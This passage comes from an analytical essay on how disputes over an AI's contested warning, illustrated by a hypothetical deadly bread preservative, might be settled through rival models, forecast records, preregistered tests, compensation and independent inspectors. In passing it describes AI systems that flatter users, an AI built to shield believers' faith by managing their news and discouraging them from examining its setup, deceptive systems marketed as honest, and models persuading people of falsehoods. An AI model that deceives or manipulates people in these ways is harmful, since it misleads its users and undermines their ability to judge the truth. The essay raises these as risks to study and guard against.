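Many experiments compare a flattering AI with a critical one, so their results don't show whether people like flattery or merely dislike being challenged. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five studies with 3,075 people. All five compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, and two also included a challenging one. The studies were mostly about close relationships, however, and a person seeking comfort after a row wants something different from a person asking whether bread is safe. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people were keener to talk to an AI about tasks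 that had a correct answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that people with strong conspiracy beliefs responded well to news chatbots that gave several points of view.

### Defending a faith or repeating the experts

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman doubted that many people would buy an AI that openly offered to lie to them. Even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* took its name from the Russian word for truth. But he thought that believers who wanted help keeping their faith might buy one that came with an excuse, such as that their religion is certainly true, and let it manage their news and social life. The AI would need a contorted explanation of why it reasons differently about taps and scripture. One of its first tasks would be to get its owner to stop thinking about how it had been set up.

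AIs could also write any number of polished arguments for beliefs that very few scientists will defend, such as the idea that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. Shulman also imagined the clerics who rule Iran noticing that some AIs undermine faith and others strengthen it. If the clerics chose the AIs that strengthen it for themselves as well as for the public, each round of advice could make them more extreme.

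In a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that chatbots are shifting it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling chatbots "a technocratising force". His main reason is that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level help to everyone, and a model that produces partisan falsehoods is a worse product and a legal risk. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports that he also thinks chatbots have advantages over human experts, because they can answer a sceptic's particular questions patiently, without talking down to anyone or threatening their status. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* made a similar case using data from a large American election survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

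The conspiracy experiments support Williams, and the preference for flattering chatbots supports Shulman. The requests on X partly support both. Republicans used Grok more and Democrats used Perplexity more, as one would expect if people were choosing an AI to suit their politics. But Renault and colleagues found that both chatbots were more likely to rate posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Grok did not simply favor the Republicans who preferred it.

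Roper thinks it unwise to rely on the companies because they own the models, have little interest in holding the powerful to account, and can change what people read. Google, for example, tested rewriting publishers' headlines. Williams concedes that experts are often biased and wrong, and that society could end up with a narrower range of opinions if chatbots all repeat what experts say.

Twenty years after the regulator approved the bread preservative, experts still consider it safe. A chatbot of the kind Williams describes would repeat that opinion, politely and with references, to anyone who asked about the superhuman AI's warning. A loyal customer who hoped to hear that the bread was safe wouldn't need to buy an AI that flattered them, because the ordinary chatbot would already be telling them so.

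## What can bring such disputes to an end

An ordinary chatbot tells the bread eater that the preservative is safe, but the superhuman AI says it is deadly. Someone who suspects either AI's company of slanting its answers may want to ask a third AI that neither company controls.

### Rivals who train their own models

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed that people with opposed interests each build or audit a model. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would train models to predict events in the world. They would then look inside each model for what it represents as true, as opposed to what it has been trained to output. Shulman expects honest attempts to give the same answer whoever makes them. He compares this to geology, where scientists from religions with incompatible creation stories agree that dinosaurs lived many millions of years ago. A voter who knows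 no geology can still see that people with reasons to disagree got the same result.

When people reject a conclusion because they distrust the AI's owner, it would help if an AI with a different owner reached the same conclusion. If an AI found a preservative deadly and the manufacturer's own model agreed, the manufacturer could hardly keep blaming the AI company's motives. Something similar has happened on X, where Musk's Grok and its rival Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

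Shulman recognises that other people will build deceptive systems and call them honest, and that a bystander who can't check their claims may be left helpless. His plan also depends on examining a model's weights to find out what it treats as true, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

### How much agreement proves

Rival models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. In a comparison of six leading models, those from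 different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company.

Suppose two models each have an error rate e of 10 percent, whether an additive is harmful or harmless, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Then:

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

The table shows what a regulator who gave the preservative a 10 percent chance of being harmful should believe after both models call it harmful.

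| Correlation between errors | Chance that both models are wrong | Regulator's new belief in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 61% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 50% |

One model alone would have raised the regulator's confidence in the conclusion to 50 percent. A second model that agreed would raise it to 90 percent if the two models' errors were unrelated, but only to 61 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

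The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. That figure may overstate the problem, because a real surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the models were much less accurate than the human forecasters on the same questions, so they probably did share some avoidable mistakes.

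Asking more models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. The problem persists as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

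Some of these shared errors may really be errors in the answer keys, as many keys on the physics tests were wrong. When a key is wrong, every good model is marked wrong for giving the right answer. This would make the best models' errors look more alike than they are.

Agreement would prove more if the rivals worked from different evidence. Geologists on different continents dig up different rocks, but every model in the bread dispute would use the same nine countries' hospital records. If one of those countries changed how it records heart disease, the change could distort the results of a model trained by the maker just as easily as those of the original. The regulator would learn more by giving the maker's model the records of a tenth country.

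### A public record of forecasts

People who have never seen an AI proved right have little reason to defer to it. A public record of its forecasts could give them a reason, and it would stop AI companies from advertising only their successes, as long as someone outside the companies chose the questions.

A common scoring method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the gap between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 percent likely, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.21. One who thinks the same but says 100 percent to sound confident can expect 0.30. The method therefore rewards people and AIs for reporting the probability they believe.

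AI forecasters have largely caught up with the best humans. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website, for the first time. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. By summer 2026, their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

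In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected their predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that on some questions the AI systems saw prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that an earlier model's forecasts had matched those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objection matters for the bread. An AI that did well by copying prices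 would have none to copy when asked whether the preservative kills people, because nobody runs a betting market on that question.

### From scored questions to the bread

The regulator's question, how many deaths a ban would prevent, is a conditional one. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AIs did significantly worse on such questions. Experts at the institute think AIs still trail the best humans on them, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

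A conditional forecast can also be right without showing what caused the outcome. A country might ban the preservative during a general campaign for healthier food, and deaths would fall whether or not the preservative had been killing anyone. The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes.

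Even an excellent record may not carry over to a new subject. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on politics and economics. They gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A bread eater could fairly say that an AI's success with elections and interest rates is little evidence that it is reliable on toxicology.

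In *Project ideas*, Finnveden suggests a closer test: training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it about what came later. A model trained on nothing written after 1980 could judge which ingredients on a list of those then in common use were harmful. The list should include artificial trans fats, which researchers later linked to heart disease, and plenty of ingredients that still seem harmless, because otherwise an AI that called every ingredient harmful would get a perfect score.

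The developers would have to keep later information out of the training data. Shulman warns that there is only one history, so training a model on whether a recession came in 2008 also gives it hints about unemployment and health in those years. A bigger problem is that the answer key may be wrong. If an ingredient it lists as harmless has been killing people unnoticed for forty years, an AI that spotted this would be marked wrong.

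Good results would still justify more trust in the AI at the outset, and readers who start with more trust should take its warning more seriously. The AI could also make new forecasts that people can check sooner. If it thinks the preservative harms the heart by raising blood pressure, it could predict how much blood pressure will rise in 500 volunteers over two months. A correct prediction wouldn't prove that the preservative kills anyone, but it would give toxicologists part of the mechanism they want.

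### Agreeing on the test first

People who dislike a result look harder for flaws in the test, and a company that wants delay can always ask for another test. Both are harder to do if everyone agrees on the test before anyone knows the result. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data, so they can't quietly switch to whichever outcome looks best.

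In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only two did. Registration may not explain the whole difference, since ordinary treatment had also improved by then, so new drugs had less benefit to add.

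In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish it whatever it finds. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or neither are more rigid in their thinking. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and the only one to survive everyone's objections was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. A moderator who belonged to none of the camps analysed the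 data.

Across two studies of 6,181 Americans, conservatives were slightly more rigid than liberals. The difference was so small that a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 percent of the time. Extremists also tended to be a little more rigid, though not on every measure. The collaborators agreed that sweeping claims about ideology and rigidity were probably unjustified. But they had not agreed beforehand how large a difference would matter, which left each camp some room to claim it had been right.

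Most adversarial collaborations end without a winner. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of them. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories but often came to hold more nuanced views. One said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than usual, largely because of long arguments over methods, but thought the results were very good. Nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

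In the bread dispute, the toxicologist who approved the preservative and a scientist from the AI company could choose the tenth country together. They could agree on how to adjust for smoking and income, and on how large a difference would support each side, before either saw the records. The maker might refuse to join, or spend two years negotiating over minor details, because another year on the market is worth 200 million dollars to it. The regulator could discourage this by setting a deadline, after which it would run its own version of the test.

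### Paying the losers

Even with an agreed test, people still lose money or reputation if the AI is right, but compensation can reduce that loss. In the earlier example of Bénabou and Tirole's theory, a manager kept a belief worth 50,000 dollars because its expected cost was only 30,000. If a guaranteed payment cut the belief's value to 20,000, the belief would no longer be worth keeping.

The United States tried something like this with tobacco farmers. From 1938 the government limited how much tobacco each farm could sell, and the right to sell it, called a quota, became valuable property. In 2004 Congress abolished the quotas and agreed to pay their owners seven dollars and growers three dollars for each pound of quota, spread over ten years. A levy on cigarette makers and importers covered the total cost of nearly ten billion dollars. The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about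 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007.

Some health groups had supported the payments as part of a bargain that would also let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The Senate passed a version with both, but the final law left out the regulation, which Congress did not approve until 2009. The buyout is good evidence that money can help people leave a harmful industry, although cheaper foreign tobacco was already pushing many farmers out. It doesn't show that farmers changed their minds about smoking. The small experiment in which heavy caffeine drinkers recalled their acts of kindness is better evidence that reducing a threat can change beliefs.

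Two years of the preservative's earnings would come to 400 million dollars. If the AI is right, the deaths the preservative causes in five days cost more than that, at 10 million dollars per death. The maker should receive the money for withdrawing the preservative, whatever it says about the science, because paying a company to say it now believes the AI would make the statement worthless.

Many people would find such a payment offensive. A widow might see the company that killed her husband collect a reward, and other companies might learn to hold out for one too. The government could reduce this problem by paying only the factory's workers, but the shareholders would bear the loss and so would still have a reason to fight.

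The toxicologist would gain nothing from a payment to the maker. She would lose standing, which money can't easily replace. The regulator could promise to judge old approvals by the evidence available at the time, so that she could admit the preservative was dangerous without admitting that she had been careless.

### Inspectors for people who can't inspect

Most bread eaters can't train a rival model or judge a statistical plan. Finnveden describes a range of people, from those who will always have to rely on a track record or someone's endorsement to those who could repeat an AI company's training themselves. Forethought proposes that as many people as possible should have a technically skilled institution they trust to check AIs for them, which would require several institutions with different political affiliations. A conservative who distrusts a university's audit might accept one from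 a conservative institute.

Forethought suggests having independent evaluators test whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. They could also test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. If people got worse, the AI might be misleading them even if each of its statements was true. Forethought also suggests banning companies from paying to have AIs speak more favourably of them, which would stop the preservative's maker from paying to influence the AI's answer.

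Finnveden's main model is the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to rely less on the president's staff for budget figures. In a survey Finnveden cites, more than thirty economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. A similar agency could use advanced AI to advise on policy. He thinks people will accept such an agency more readily before they know its AI's conclusions. It would therefore have to exist before the dispute starts. If the government founded one this year to investigate bread, the maker would say its conclusion had been decided in advance.

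The nearest precedent in a dispute over health is the Health Effects Institute, whose reanalysis confirmed the main air pollution findings but did not end the argument. An inspector of AIs would face the same limit. It might establish that nobody had tampered with the AI, that the AI gave the maker and the campaigners the same answer, and that its record was genuine, but the AI could still have mistaken an effect of heart disease for its cause.

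People can also trust the wrong inspector. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a mediocre or slanted tool could win people's trust early and keep it, partly by recommending itself over its rivals. It suggests recording how each tool works and behaves, and letting outsiders examine the records. It also suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives concentrate on evaluating AIs, which is cheaper than building them.

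### Why persuasion is no substitute

Because all this is slow, an AI company might be tempted to have its AI persuade people. Eight minutes of conversation with an AI weakened many people's belief in conspiracy theories, so a few million conversations could probably shift public opinion about bread.

But GPT-4o, without its usual safeguards, was as good at strengthening belief in conspiracies as at weakening it. The maker could have a similar AI argue that the preservative is safe. If both AIs were equally persuasive, people would end up believing whichever one they had talked to last, or the one whose company could pay for more conversations. Finnveden fears that people's beliefs could come to depend less on what is true and more on what the AIs' controllers want.

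A convincing case from an AI is very weak evidence if the AI can argue almost as well for falsehoods. It would be stronger evidence if the AI could convince a reader of 80 percent of true claims but only 20 percent of false ones. A reader who gave a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, and then found that AI's case for it convincing, should raise that estimate to 31 percent.

Forethought therefore wants researchers to measure how much better AIs are at persuading people of true things than of false ones, and to find out which kinds of argument help people reach the truth. For example, an AI might have to break its case into steps that readers can spot-check. Finnveden suggests training other AIs to point out arguments that would sound equally convincing for a false conclusion. In the bread example, "the company made a fortune from this" is such an argument, because it would be just as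 true of a harmless preservative.

### When the regulator can stop arguing

The regulator may not need to settle whether the AI is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 28 percent chance that the preservative is harmful. It also thinks the agreed test on the tenth country has a 60 percent chance of finding a link if the preservative is harmful, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Finding a link would raise the regulator's estimate to 54 percent, and finding none would lower it to 16 percent.

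Whether that matters depends on the price of a replacement. If the AI is right, the deaths cost 30 billion dollars a year. If a replacement would cost each of 300 million consumers 30 dollars a year, or 9 billion in total, the regulator should make the switch only if the chance of harm is above 30 percent. The test result would then determine whether to switch.

If a replacement cost each eater only 3 dollars, the regulator should switch at anything above 3 percent, so it should switch whatever the test finds. The toxicologist and the AI company could keep disagreeing while the bakeries changed their recipe. The maker would probably then dispute the replacement's price, but that is much easier to check than a death rate of 1 in 100,000.
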